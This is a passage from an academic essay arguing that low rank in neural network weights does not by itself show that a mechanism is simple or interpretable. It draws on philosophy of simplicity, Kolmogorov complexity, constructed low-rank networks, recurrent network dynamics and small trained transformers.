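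The philosopher Elliott Sober denies that any single justification for parsimony holds everywhere. According to Baker, Sober thinks an appeal to parsimony is reasonable only given background assumptions about the subject. In one of Sober's examples, psychological egoism, the theory that people ultimately want only their own good, posits fewer ultimate desires than its rival theory of motivation but more beliefs about how to satisfy them. Which theory is more parsimonious therefore depends on whether one counts desires or beliefs. Similarly, a network may have few directions in its weight matrices but many nonlinear units between them.

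Sober's *Black box inference* (1998) proposes an empirical test for whether to posit a variable between observed causes and observed effects, and applies it to whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. A rank-one layer contains such a variable by mathematical necessity, the single number it passes on, whatever the layer does. The variable's existence is therefore no evidence that it stands for anything a person would recognize.

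Theories can also be compared for simplicity only if they explain the same facts. Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, defines a simpler theory as one that explains the same facts as its rivals with fewer theoretical requirements. Comparisons of rank often fail to meet a similar condition. The language model whose effective rank on text fell during training on time series also got worse at text, so it was not performing the same task more simply. Even when two explanations cover the same facts, rank may not help to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that explained the same model in inconsistent ways. Both explanations are of the same weights, so the rank of those weights gives no reason to prefer either one.

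### Grue and the language of description

Conciseness distinguishes complex parts from simple ones, but it depends on the language of the description. Nelson Goodman gave the classic illustration in 1955. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before a chosen future date, or blue and not examined before then. The definition of "bleen" is the same with the two colors swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue.

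Whether "All emeralds are green" is a shorter hypothesis than "All emeralds are grue" depends on the language in which they are stated. In English, the first looks simpler because the definition of "grue" is long and mentions a date. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need the date to define "green" instead. They would call an object green if it is grue and examined before that date, or if it is bleen and not examined before then.

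The usual reply comes from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. Take two programming languages, A and B, that can each express any computation. To turn a program in B into a program in A, put an interpreter in front of it, meaning a fixed program in A that runs programs written in B. If the interpreter is $c$ bits long, then for every object $x$

$$K_A(x) \le K_B(x) + c.$$

The same holds in the other direction, with its own constant. This result is the invariance theorem. In *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023) trace it to Kolmogorov's first paper on the subject, in 1965. The constants don't depend on $x$, so they become negligible for objects with long enough descriptions. Baker concludes that the theorem at least partly answers the charge of language relativity.

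The theorem is much less useful for a single small mechanism. Suppose the interpreters are 1,000 bits long in both directions, or 125 characters of code. The theorem then guarantees that the same object has the shorter description in both languages only if the two description lengths differ by more than 2,000 bits. The random permutation and the random rank-one matrix from the earlier comparison take 296 and 2,032 bits, a difference of 1,736, so their order could be reversed in the other language. Interpreters for practical languages are usually far longer than 125 characters, which makes the required difference larger. Even a constant of a million bits would hardly matter for a whole model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, or 128 billion bits, but people try to understand one mechanism at a time.

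The earlier counting argument shows that only a few objects can have short descriptions in any language, even a contrived one, but a trained mechanism may well be one of them. A mechanism that does something useful is the sort of object that has a short description in some languages but not in others.

### Rotation and human labels

Rank seems to escape this problem. Because rotation leaves it unchanged, people who use different perpendicular axes will always agree on the effective rank.

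People attach labels to particular directions. Suppose a layer's activations have two coordinates, $x$ for how formal a text is and $y$ for how angry it is. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the coordinates are $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$. There are still two dimensions, but neither coordinate has an everyday name. As with grue, the relation is symmetrical, since someone whose vocabulary started with the two mixtures would have to define formality as a mixture of them.

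The singular value decomposition picks out particular directions only where the singular values differ. When two are equal, rotating their singular vectors within the plane they span gives an equally valid decomposition. If a matrix's effective rank equals its exact rank and is at least two, all its nonzero singular values are equal, so the decomposition doesn't pick out any particular directions within the space their singular vectors span.

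Other parts of the network can break the symmetry. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so rotating the activations just before it generally changes what the network computes. Even then, the directions a network uses may not be the ones a person would label first. One way for a network to multiply two numbers is to approximate the two squares in

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

with ReLU units. Someone who knows the identity can follow the calculation. Someone who looks only for $x$ and $y$ will find units that respond to odd mixtures of the two. Both people are looking at a two-dimensional mechanism, and the difference between them is a piece of algebra that one of them knows.

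Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts readers start with and on what they want to do with it. A crude intervention requires less detail than a safety guarantee. They also argue that anyone interpreting a network must choose a level of precision and a way to measure it. The formula for effective rank fixes how much a weak direction counts, regardless of the explanation's purpose.

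### Understanding as compression

Philosophers often take it for granted that a short description, once found, is easy to understand. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, calls the practical appeal of simple theories transparent and finds the puzzle in how simplicity can be a guide to truth. Belot, in *Sober as a Judge*, quotes a passage from Sober's 2015 book *Ockham's Razors* that takes the same view. It says that simple theories may obviously be easy to remember and understand, and that the hard problem is what people can learn from them about the world. Neural networks pose the opposite problem. Researchers can read every weight exactly, so they already have a true and complete description, but they lack one that a person can understand.

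*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) argues that simplicity and understanding are directly linked. On this account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. The person needs both the representation and a process for generating that information from it. What counts as useful depends on the context.

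Someone who understands logic, for example, remembers some rules and a general strategy and rebuilds a 30-step proof from them when needed, instead of storing it line by line. Wilkenfeld recalls a student who memorized an entire proof for an exam and would have been lost after forgetting one step. The student knew the same proof as an experienced logician but had no smaller representation to rebuild it from.

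Low rank may aid understanding because it reduces the number of parameters someone has to store, but Wilkenfeld doesn't think that every compression helps. A computer might shorten a proof by exploiting runs of similar symbols, but a person who memorized the shortened version would understand the proof no better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point about a zip file, which is smaller than the original file but not obviously easier to understand. Wilkenfeld also says that the choice of language matters little if the data are rich enough, but a single small mechanism may not provide such rich data.

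Logic offers a close parallel to low rank. Textbooks usually give it several connectives, such as "not", "and" and "or", but a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, can replace them all. The stroke, written here as $p \uparrow q$, means "not both $p$ and $q$". "Not $p$" becomes $p \uparrow p$, "$p$ and $q$" becomes $(p \uparrow q) \uparrow (p \uparrow q)$, and "$p$ or $q$" becomes $(p \uparrow p) \uparrow (q \uparrow q)$. No system could have fewer connectives, but most people find this one much harder to work with. The philosopher Paul Humphreys used this example to object to theories that equate understanding with having fewer basic elements. Wilkenfeld answers that most people can only memorize such a system by brute force, so it compresses nothing for them.

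A rank-one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 8,191 free parameters, which is too many for anyone to keep in mind. Being able to run the matrix on a computer isn't enough to understand it, since on Wilkenfeld's account a person who knows only which button starts a program understands very little. But someone who discovers that the input direction tracks whether a text is in French can predict much of what the matrix does. Most of the useful compression then comes from that label. Low rank helps by leaving only one input direction to label, but it doesn't guarantee that any label fits.

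*Compressing Graphs* proposes a later model of understanding, which combines compression with the idea that people grasp how the parts of a subject are connected. The model represents what a person understands as a graph. On this view, a count of the parts leaves out the connections between them.

### Logical depth

A short description can take an enormous amount of work to unpack. In a 1965 remark quoted by Semenov and colleagues, Kolmogorov observed that some objects have a very short program but require "unrealistically long computations" to rebuild from it.

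They also give a proof. For any computable time limit that depends only on a string's length $n$, however generous, there is an $n$-bit string that no program shorter than $n$ bits can output within the limit, because there are $2^n$ strings and fewer than $2^n$ shorter programs. A program can output the first such string using only the number $n$ and a fixed search procedure. For a string of a million bits, $n$ takes about 20 bits to write down. But this short program has to run for longer than the time limit, because the string was chosen so that no program shorter than $n$ bits can output it within the limit.

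Leonard Adleman gave a more concrete example in 1979. The phrase "the largest prime factor of $2^{136}+1$" identifies a number exactly, but finding it requires factoring a 41-digit number. A laptop can now do this in seconds, while a person with pencil and paper has little hope. The difficulty of recovering an object from its description therefore depends on who or what has to do it.

Charles Bennett turned this idea into a measure called logical depth. A string's depth is the least time needed to compute it with a program at most $s$ bits longer than the shortest one. Allowing $s$ extra bits keeps the measure from jumping when a slightly longer program is much faster. A long row of ones is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program more or less contains it. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic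 Information Measures* (2012) explains that the digits of π are deeper because they have a short program that takes considerable time to run.

Bennett's blog post *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) connects depth with objects that carry internal evidence of a complicated history. Bennett showed that no fast deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, a result that *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) calls the slow-growth law.

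Trained networks are good candidates for logical depth. Suppose researchers train a network on arithmetic problems that a short rule generates. The rule, the training code and the random seed may fit into a few kilobytes, and running them again under identical conditions reproduces every weight. The network therefore has a short description whatever the rank of its matrices. But nobody can learn how the trained network does arithmetic by reading the code. They would have to run the training and then study the resulting network, which was the original problem. A mechanism can therefore have a short description in Kolmogorov's sense without anyone understanding it.

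Low rank reduces the work of using a matrix once someone has it. Multiplying an input by a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 16.8 million multiplications, or about 194 days by hand at one per second. With a rank of 8, it takes 65,536, or about 18 hours. But a person who did these calculations would still not know what the eight intermediate numbers meant.

### Concepts that people lack

The few numbers in a low-rank mechanism might stand for something no person has a word for. Rudolf Clausius named entropy in 1865. Before then, a physicist who found a direction that tracked the entropy of a gas would probably have needed a long description of a strange combination of temperature and volume, even though the mechanism had only one dimension. After learning the concept, the physicist could have described it in one word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of conciseness allows for this, because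 it measures an explanation's length relative to what the reader already knows.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish concepts that people could learn with effort from "alien concepts", which no explanation could make comprehensible to people. They argue that if alien concepts are important to what a network computes, the whole project of interpreting it may fail, though they don't claim to have found any. Measuring rank doesn't help find alien concepts, because one could lie along a single direction as easily as a familiar concept could.

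### The weak principle of explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability research depends on an assumption they call the principle of explanatory optimism. Its weak form is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligence that contains implicit explanatory knowledge, as long as that intelligence belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". The strong form replaces "most" with "all". Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, and they leave the complexity class for others to define, so nobody can test the principle yet.

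Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, rely on the weak principle to connect compression with understanding. They divide the complexity of an explanation into two parts. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to state a network's components and how they fit together, which a computer can measure. Interpretation complexity is how hard it is to relate those components to human concepts, which depends on the reader. Rewriting a network more briefly improves the explanation only if it reduces representation complexity by at least as much as it increases interpretation complexity. A rewrite that removes 1,000 bits of representation complexity but adds 1,500 bits of interpretation complexity makes the explanation worse.

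Because it is hard to measure how difficult a representation is for people to understand, Gauderis and colleagues propose building that difficulty into the description length. They choose a code that gives shorter descriptions to representations they expect people to find interpretable, such as sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical ones. If this code ranks representations in the same order as their difficulty for people, then any rewrite that shortens the description also makes the representation easier to understand.

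This makes low dimensionality an assumption about what people find easy, so the theorem can't also be evidence for that assumption. Gauderis and colleagues say that none of their formal results assume the principle is true, and they warn that "a concise description is not necessarily easy for a human to interpret." They base their case that concise descriptions are usually easy to interpret on practical experience with compressed models.

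They also draw on a theorem that large networks can break many functions into a manageable number of small steps, each depending on only a few variables. By their account, this covers every function that a computer can calculate efficiently. But a function built from small steps can still be hard to follow as a whole. Cryptographic hash functions are among the functions covered, and they scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can trace the result in their head, even though each step is elementary.

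Even if the weak principle is true, it doesn't justify inferring that a mechanism is understandable because it has low rank. Suppose a network has 100 equally important mechanisms and people can understand 80 of them, which satisfies the principle. The 20 they can't understand could be the 20 with the lowest rank, since the principle places no condition on rank. If people could understand all 100, low rank would still not be evidence that a mechanism is understandable, since high-rank mechanisms would be just as understandable.

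The word "most" is also a problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that one could measure it by the share of variance an explanation accounts for. In the first section's example matrix, an explanation of only the strongest direction would account for 94 percent of the total squared strength, yet the network's output could depend on the other 6 percent. The principle also concerns what people could eventually understand with the right help, while a researcher who measures a low effective rank usually wants to know whether the mechanism is understandable now.

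To infer from low effective rank that a mechanism is interpretable, one must also assume that people can understand low-rank mechanisms more often than high-rank ones that perform comparable functions. Sober thinks every appeal to parsimony requires a local assumption of this kind, specific to the subject being studied. The assumption could hold for some architectures and tasks but not others, and researchers can find out only by examining networks.

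## Constructed low-rank networks that compute complicated functions

The one-parameter formulas described earlier store a dataset in the digits of a single number, and that number needs far more digits than a weight in a real network has. A network with many units can instead reproduce an arbitrary table of answers using small whole-number weights, even though both of its weight matrices have rank one.

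### A lookup table with rank-one weights

Suppose the input is ten bits, $x_0$ to $x_9$, and the task is to answer 1 or 0 for each of the 1,024 possible inputs. There are $2^{1024}$ possible tables of answers. By the earlier counting argument, almost all of them take about 1,024 bits to state.

The network first gives the bits the weights 1, 2, 4, ..., 512 and adds them up:

$$s = x_0 + 2x_1 + 4x_2 + \ldots + 512x_9.$$

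This is ordinary binary notation, so every input gets its own whole number from 0 to 1,023. A layer of 1,024 ReLU units then receives $s$, each unit with a different bias:

$$h_j = \text{ReLU}(s + 1 - j), \qquad j = 0, 1, \ldots, 1023.$$

The output is the weighted sum $\sum_j w_j h_j$. Unit $j$ stays at zero until $s$ reaches $j$, then rises by one at every further step. One can therefore choose $w_0$ to get the answer for $s=0$ right, then choose $w_1$ to correct the answer for $s=1$, and so on, because each new unit leaves all the earlier answers alone. If the answers are $y_0, y_1, \ldots$, the weights come out as

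$$w_j = y_j - 2y_{j-1} + y_{j-2},$$

with zeros for the answers before $y_0$. Since every answer is 0 or 1, every output weight is a whole number from −2 to 2.

A two-bit version is small enough to check by hand. The "exclusive or" of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so its values for $s = 0, 1, 2, 3$ are 0, 1, 1, 0. The formula gives the weights 0, 1, −1, −1, and the network computes $\text{ReLU}(s) - \text{ReLU}(s-1) - \text{ReLU}(s-2)$. At $s=3$ this is $3-2-1=0$, as required.

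In the ten-bit network, the first weight matrix has 1,024 rows and 10 columns. Every row is 1, 2, 4, ..., 512, so the rank is one. The second matrix is a single row of 1,024 numbers, so it also has rank one, as it would in any network with one output. The rank of the first matrix is therefore more informative.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves more generally that, for any $n$ different inputs with $d$ coordinates and any $n$ target values, some network with one ReLU layer and $2n+d$ weights matches every target. For the ten-bit tables, that is 2,058 weights: 10 for the bits, 1,024 biases and 1,024 output weights. The proof projects the inputs onto one direction along which no two coincide, then puts one unit's threshold just below each projected input. Because every unit uses the same direction, the first weight matrix has rank one however many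 coordinates the inputs have.

### Where the table is stored

In this design, only the output weights depend on the answers.

| Part of the network | Size | Rank | Changes with the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights | 1,024 by 10 | 1 | no |
| Biases | 1,024 | not covered by rank | no |
| Hidden activations, all inputs | 1,024 by 1,024 | 1,024 | no |
| Output weights | 1 by 1,024 | 1 | yes |

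A table whose entries are all 1 and a table filled in by coin tosses have the same first layer, the same hidden activations, and output matrices of the same rank. Measuring rank anywhere in the network therefore cannot distinguish the two tables.

A variant of the design stores the table in the biases. For whole numbers, $\text{ReLU}(s-k+1) - \text{ReLU}(s-k)$ is 0 below $k$ and 1 from $k$ onwards, so two units can make the output jump at any chosen point. A random table switches between 0 and 1 about 512 times, which takes about 1,024 units. The output weights repeat the pattern +1, −1, −1, +1, and the biases record where the jumps are. One sentence can describe both weight matrices, but the network still takes about 1,024 bits to specify because of its biases, which rank doesn't measure.

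Both versions need the nonlinearity. If the units passed on their inputs unchanged, the output would be a straight line in $s$, which can fit a table of zeros and ones only if the table is all zeros or all ones.

This is consistent with the earlier result that low rank caps description length. The cap for a rank-one matrix of 1 by 1,024 is 1,024 free parameters, the same as for any matrix of that shape, because low rank doesn't reduce the number of free parameters when one side of the matrix has length one.

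The network needs $s$ to be accurate only to about one part in 2,000, or 11 bits. Its output follows a straight line between the answers at neighbouring whole numbers, so an error of just under half a unit in $s$ still leaves the output on the correct side of ½. Half precision, a common 16-bit format, represents every whole number up to 2,048 exactly. Bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in language models, does so only up to 256, so it would round some neighbouring values of $s$ to the same number. Size is a more serious limit, because each extra input bit doubles the number of units. A complete table for 30 bits would need about a billion units.

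The hidden activations have high rank because the ReLU units bend at different points. As $s$ increases, the activations trace a path that turns in a new direction at every whole number. The path has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but an embedding dimension of 1,024, since the matrix of activations for all inputs is triangular with ones on its diagonal and therefore has full rank.

The *effective* rank of this matrix is only about 3, because its strongest singular value accounts for about 75 percent of the total and its three strongest for 91 percent. The effective rank would therefore be 1 in the weights and about 3 in the activations, whichever table the network held. But the strong directions only track slow changes across the whole range of $s$. A random table flips between neighbouring numbers about half the time, and the network needs the weak directions to reproduce those flips. Keeping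 only the three strongest directions would turn the output into a smooth curve and lose the table.

A person can still follow how this network works, since it numbers the inputs and looks up the answers in a table. But if the table is random, its contents can't be stated briefly. The example therefore shows that a mechanism can use few dimensions without having a short description, but it leaves open whether a low-rank mechanism can be hard to follow.

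### Low-rank recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, the units' outputs return as inputs, so the activity keeps changing over time. Neuroscientists use such networks as models of brain circuits. In a standard version with $N$ units, the total input $x_i$ to unit $i$ changes according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(I_i - x_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\,\phi(x_j)\Big).$$

Here $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, $\phi$ is an S-shaped function that limits each unit's output, $I_i$ is input from outside, and $\tau$ sets the speed. If the matrix $J$ has rank $R$, one can write it as

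$$J_{ij} = \frac{m_i^{(1)} n_j^{(1)} + \ldots + m_i^{(R)} n_j^{(R)}}{N}.$$

The network thus computes $R$ weighted sums of its outputs, using the patterns $n^{(r)}$ as weights, and feeds these sums back along the patterns $m^{(r)}$. Without outside input, activity in any other direction shrinks by a factor of $e$ every $\tau$, to less than 1 percent of its initial size after $5\tau$. From then on, $R$ numbers describe the whole state. For 1,000 units and a rank of 2, the connections have 3,996 free parameters instead of a million, and two numbers describe the state instead of 1,000.

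In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) added a low-rank part to a recurrent network's random connections and found that they could predict the main features of its activity from the angles between a few vectors. Researchers could already train recurrent networks on many tasks, but they could explain how the connections produced the behaviour only in special cases.

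A network with a rank-one part has three vectors to consider: $m$, $n$ and the outside input $I$. If $m$ and $n$ are perpendicular and $I$ has no component along $n$, the network only passes on the input's pattern. If $I$ overlaps with $n$, the pattern $m$ appears as well. If $m$ and $n$ overlap strongly enough, the feedback sustains itself and the network has two stable states, so it can store one bit.

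Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used these rules to design networks for four tasks. A rank of two was enough for the hardest task, which was to weigh one of two streams of evidence depending on the context. The responses of single units were confusing, since the same input made activity rise in some, fall in others and do both in others still, but the average path of the population's activity lay in a plane.

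In another clear case, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-two network to remember two bits (*Latent computing by biological neural networks*). A plot of its two-dimensional state shows four stable points, one for each combination of the bits. Adding a constant input made two of them disappear. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* calls low-rank recurrent networks interpretable because their dynamics are tractable, and results like these explain that view.

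### What rank leaves open

These examples are easy to interpret partly because the patterns $m$ and $n$ have little structure. In *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) studied patterns with more structure. They divided the units into populations and drew each unit's entries in $m$ and $n$ from a bell-shaped distribution specific to its population.

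A network with a single population whose patterns average zero has at most two stable resting states, whatever its rank. A rank-one network with two populations can have three, because one population dominates when activity is weak and the other when it is strong. A rank-two network with six populations can have six stable states, arranged in a ring, and a rank-three network with eight populations can have 14.

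Beiran and colleagues proved that with enough populations, a network of rank $R$ can approximate any $R$-dimensional dynamical system as closely as desired. The result holds within a bounded region and requires the system's rule of motion to be bounded and piecewise continuous. The proof follows from writing out how the $R$ numbers $\kappa_1, \ldots, \kappa_R$ that describe the state change:

$$\tau\frac{d\kappa_r}{dt} = -\kappa_r + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i^{(r)}\,\phi\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{R} m_i^{(l)}\kappa_l + b_i\Big),$$

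where $b_i$ is a constant input to unit $i$. The sum on the right is an ordinary network with one hidden layer, which takes in $R$ numbers, passes them through $N$ hidden units and gives out $R$ numbers. A classic theorem establishes that such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if it has enough hidden units. The lookup table has the same shape, with a single number feeding a very wide layer. In both cases rank restricts the narrow part and leaves the wide part free.

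The theorem sets no limit on how many populations a system might need. Beiran and colleagues used rank-two networks to imitate the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-dimensional system that settles into an uneven cycle. A network with 15 populations produced a similar cycle with errors in its shape and frequency, and one with 35 was more accurate. The method fits six numbers per population at this rank, so describing the more accurate network took 210 fitted numbers instead of 90, although both networks had rank two.

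A third dimension makes chaos possible. The best-known example is the system that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection in the air:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

The path of $(x,y,z)$ loops around one of two centres and switches between them at irregular times. Small differences between paths grow about tenfold every 2.5 units of time, so two paths that start a millionth apart are completely different after about 15 units, or roughly 20 loops.

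Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, trained a 512-unit network to follow a noisy version of the Lorenz system. They restricted the connections so that the activity stayed in a low-dimensional space, and trained the hidden layer to match the system's rule of motion. When they ran the network by itself, its activity in that space traced out the Lorenz system's two-lobed shape.

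For a network of 512 units with three dimensions and three noise sources, their formula gives 3,596 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the 262,144 possible connections. Lorenz's three equations above are much shorter still, but measuring the network's rank wouldn't reveal them. A rank-three network could just as well follow a rule of motion that has no short formula, or settle to rest. Even someone who knows Lorenz's equations can't predict the path for long.

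Low rank confines the inputs to a recurrent network's units to a few dimensions, but their outputs can still spread over many. Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, show this with an exactly solvable model. The units sit on a ring, and the connection strength between two units varies as the cosine of the angle between them, so the connectivity has rank 2. Each unit is fully on when its input is zero or more and off otherwise. As the two-dimensional state circles repeatedly, the units switch on and off in turn. In the limit of infinitely many units, their outputs span infinitely many linear dimensions.

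The effective rank of the outputs depends heavily on the formula used. It is about 4.9 when computed from the eigenvalues that Schmutz and colleagues derive for the covariance matrix, but it grows without limit as the network gets larger when computed from the singular values of the outputs themselves. Both calculations describe the same two-dimensional mechanism, which is one reason the dimensionality that neuroscientists measure in brains is hard to interpret.

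### Two numbers that can run any program

Two dimensions are enough for any computation if precision is unlimited. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of rules, and it can run any program that an ordinary computer can. In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that repeatedly applying a simple map of the plane can simulate any Turing machine.

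The idea is to store the tape in the digits of two numbers. Suppose the tape contains only 1s, 2s and blanks, and a blank counts as 0. The symbols from the head rightwards become the decimal digits of $x$, and the symbols to its left, starting with the nearest, become the digits of $y$. If $x = 0.112$ and $y = 0.21$, the head is over a 1. To write a 2 there and move one cell to the right, the map computes

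$$x \to 10x - 1 = 0.12, \qquad y \to \frac{y + 2}{10} = 0.221.$$

The first digit of $x$ is gone, and the new symbol is now the first digit of $y$. Moving left works the same way in reverse. The whole-number part of $x$ can record the machine's current state, which determines which rules apply.

Each combination of state and nearby symbols has its own formula of this kind, a linear map plus a constant that applies to one region of the plane. A machine with 10 states needs at most 90 regions, one for every combination of state, symbol under the head and symbol to its left. The map has to rewrite digits as well as shift them, and *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (2020) warns against assuming that shifting alone is enough.

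Earlier work had shown that certain recurrent neural networks can carry out any computation, and one can view these networks as piecewise-linear maps in many dimensions. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994) prove in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* that similar maps need only two dimensions to carry out any computation, and that in one dimension the maps have to be more complex.

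Such maps can simulate any computer, so the limits on predicting what computers do also apply to them. *Undecidable problems* (2012) states Moore's theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every piecewise-linear map of the plane with rational coefficients and every rational starting point, whether the path ever reaches $(0,0)$. Particular maps may be easy to analyse, but there is no general method, even when every coefficient is known exactly. *Classical billiards can compute* (2025) proves a similar result, that no algorithm can decide in general whether a ball bouncing between fixed walls in two dimensions repeats its path.

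These results depend on unlimited precision. Each cell of the tape takes up a digit, and every move to the right multiplies an error in $x$ by 10. With the 16 digits of ordinary scientific computing, a rounding error reaches the first digit after about 16 such moves. A fixed map on two 16-bit numbers has only $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible states, so it must start repeating within that many steps, and one can answer any question about its future by running it.

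*Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations* (2021) shows that smooth systems in one or two dimensions can simulate Turing machines even with small errors. But as *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* (2026) notes, this requires an unbounded range of values. The numbers can then grow without limit instead of needing ever more decimal places, but a real network has neither unlimited range nor unlimited precision.

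*The computational capacity of the Logistic family* also cites Cotler and Rezchikov's condition that any such imitation must specify simple procedures for encoding the input and reading out the result. Otherwise, those procedures could do the hard part of the computation themselves. The digit scheme meets this condition because its encoder only copies symbols into decimal places.

### Computing on encrypted data

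A mechanism can also be hard to follow because its activity is encrypted. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, use homomorphic encryption to show how much a system's activity patterns can differ from what it computes. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting them. Each step produces new encrypted values, which anyone with the key can decrypt to recover the corresponding step of the original computation.

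A scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 shows the principle. The key is a secret odd number $p$. To encrypt a bit $b$, choose a large random number $q$ and a small random number $r$, and compute

$$c = pq + 2r + b.$$

The ciphertext $c$ decrypts to 0 if dividing it by $p$ leaves an even remainder, and to 1 if the remainder is odd. With $p = 1{,}001$, one encryption of the bit 1 is 37,044 and another is 52,063, and their remainders are 7 and 11. Their sum leaves a remainder of 18, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, the exclusive or of 1 and 1. Their product leaves 77, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1, the value of "1 and 1". These two operations, with the constant 1, are enough to build any logical circuit. The remainders grow with each multiplication and must stay below $p$, so practical schemes use far larger numbers and refresh the encrypted values from time to time.

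Someone who recorded these values without knowing the key would mostly see the effects of the random number $q$. If 64 units each held a separate encryption of the same bit, their mean-centered activations would have an effective rank close to 64, even though together they encoded only one bit. Someone with the key could read every step. The activations and their rank are the same with or without the key, so rank can't determine whether a person can read the computation.

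Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a system can compute systematically without representing anything in a form that a simple decoder can read. They also note that their example, homomorphic encryption, is too slow for many practical uses. Practical constraints like this may push brains and trained networks towards more straightforward representations.

### Whether training finds such systems

A similar reply applies to all these constructions, since someone designed them by hand and training may seldom produce anything like them. The reply matters because low rank could be evidence of simplicity without proving it. Suppose 90 percent of simple mechanisms have low rank but only 30 percent of complicated ones do. Finding low rank would then triple the odds that a mechanism is simple. If 90 percent of complicated mechanisms also had low rank, finding it would leave the odds unchanged. The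 lookup table and a construction in which 64 superposed circuits sum to rank-one matrices show that complicated mechanisms can have low rank, but not how many do.

Weight decay penalizes the lookup table in particular. Scaling a ReLU unit's input weights and bias up and its output weight down by the same factor doesn't change what the network computes. If the input weights have length $a$ and the output weight is $w$, the smallest sum of squares this rescaling can reach is $2a|w|$, ignoring the bias. In the lookup table, $a$ is about 591 for every unit and $|w|$ averages about 1 for a random table, so the minimum for all 1,024 units is about 1.2 million.

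A different network can store the same table with a much smaller weight decay penalty. It has one unit for each input whose answer is 1, and each unit responds only to its own input, with weights of +1 for the bits that should be 1 and −1 for the bits that should be 0. With about 512 such units, each with input weights of length $\sqrt{10}$, the penalty is only about 3,200. The first weight matrix typically has rank 10, the highest possible. So in networks with one hidden layer, weight decay favors the full-rank way of storing a random table by a factor of nearly 400. Greater depth makes weight decay more favorable to low rank, but even then Jacot never saw training reach the winding one-dimensional solutions described earlier.

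Universal computation also seems to be rare among simple systems. *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* studies one-dimensional maps with a single adjustable parameter. It distinguishes between universality that comes from the dynamics and universality that depends on information hidden in the parameter, and finds that the first kind is "a zero-measure phenomenon". A parameter picked at random therefore has zero probability of producing it. Training doesn't pick parameters at random, but it would be unlikely to reach such a value unless something strongly favored it.

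However, ordinary training can store an arbitrary table when fitting the data requires one. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, an image network called Inception learned random labels for all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. Specifying these labels takes about 166,000 bits. The network scored about 10 percent on new images, which is chance. It still learned every training label when the experimenters added weight decay. They didn't restrict the rank of the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that training would store such a table in low-rank weights.

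A network can produce complicated dynamics even when a researcher limits its rank in advance. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues restricted the rank of their Lorenz network's connections, then trained it using backpropagation, the usual way of computing weight changes. The trained network matched its complicated target.

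## Controlled experiments on small trained networks

Small trained networks are a better guide than hand-built ones to what training produces. Researchers know the exact task, can train the same network many times and can sometimes check an interpretation against every possible input. In the case that most favours low rank as a sign of interpretability, the meaning of a circuit of nearly rank one can be stated in one sentence. In other experiments, a network's strongest directions don't account for everything it computes.

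### A rank-one circuit that a person can read

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and each number is a token, the unit of text such a model processes. These transformers had 32 dimensions, a single attention layer and no ReLU units. On average, they answered correctly on 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible lists.

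An attention layer computes a list of numbers called a query from the token at the current position, and another list called a key from each token it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that token gets in the layer's output. In these models the answer comes from the last position, so two 64 by 64 matrices describe most of the mechanism. The first gives the attention score for each pair of last token and attended token, and the second gives each attended token's effect on the score of every possible answer. The last token also affects the output directly, but this effect is small.

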